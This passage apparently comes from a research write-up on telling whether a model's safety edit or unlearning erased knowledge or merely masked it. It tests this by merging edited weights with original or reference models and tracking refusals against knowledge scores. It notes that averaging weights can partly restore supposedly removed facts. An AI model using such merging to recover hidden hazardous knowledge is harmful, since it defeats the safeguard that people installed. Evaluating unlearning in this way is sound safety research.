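A merging test for masking would need to measure at least behaviour and knowledge at every mixing weight. The behaviour score could be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and the knowledge score could come from a test that refusals don't block, such as multiple-choice questions. If refusals change while knowledge stays high all the way to the edited model, the edit masked the knowledge. If both change together, the result is ambiguous, as it is for the two edits to the toy model.

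The test would also need the same control as a barrier measurement, an ordinary fine-tune with matching training settings. If refusals fade gradually as the original weights are mixed back in, and a newly learned skill such as summarizing reports fades in the same way, then the gradual fading is not specific to the safety edit.

Merging the edited model with a reference model would be more informative than merging it with the original, because the reference model doesn't contain the facts the edit was meant to remove. If neither model can produce those facts but the merged model can, they almost certainly came from the edited model. In the toy model, the erased version can serve as the reference, and averaging it with the masked version partly restores every fact.

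Cheng and Amiri ran a similar test along paths between unlearned and retrained models. NPO models showed no such recovery there, although they relearn quickly in other experiments. A failure to recover is therefore weak evidence of erasure. Similarly, in the toy model, the test would miss all 100 facts if the reference model's gate were closed as well, because its average with the masked model would still output 0.
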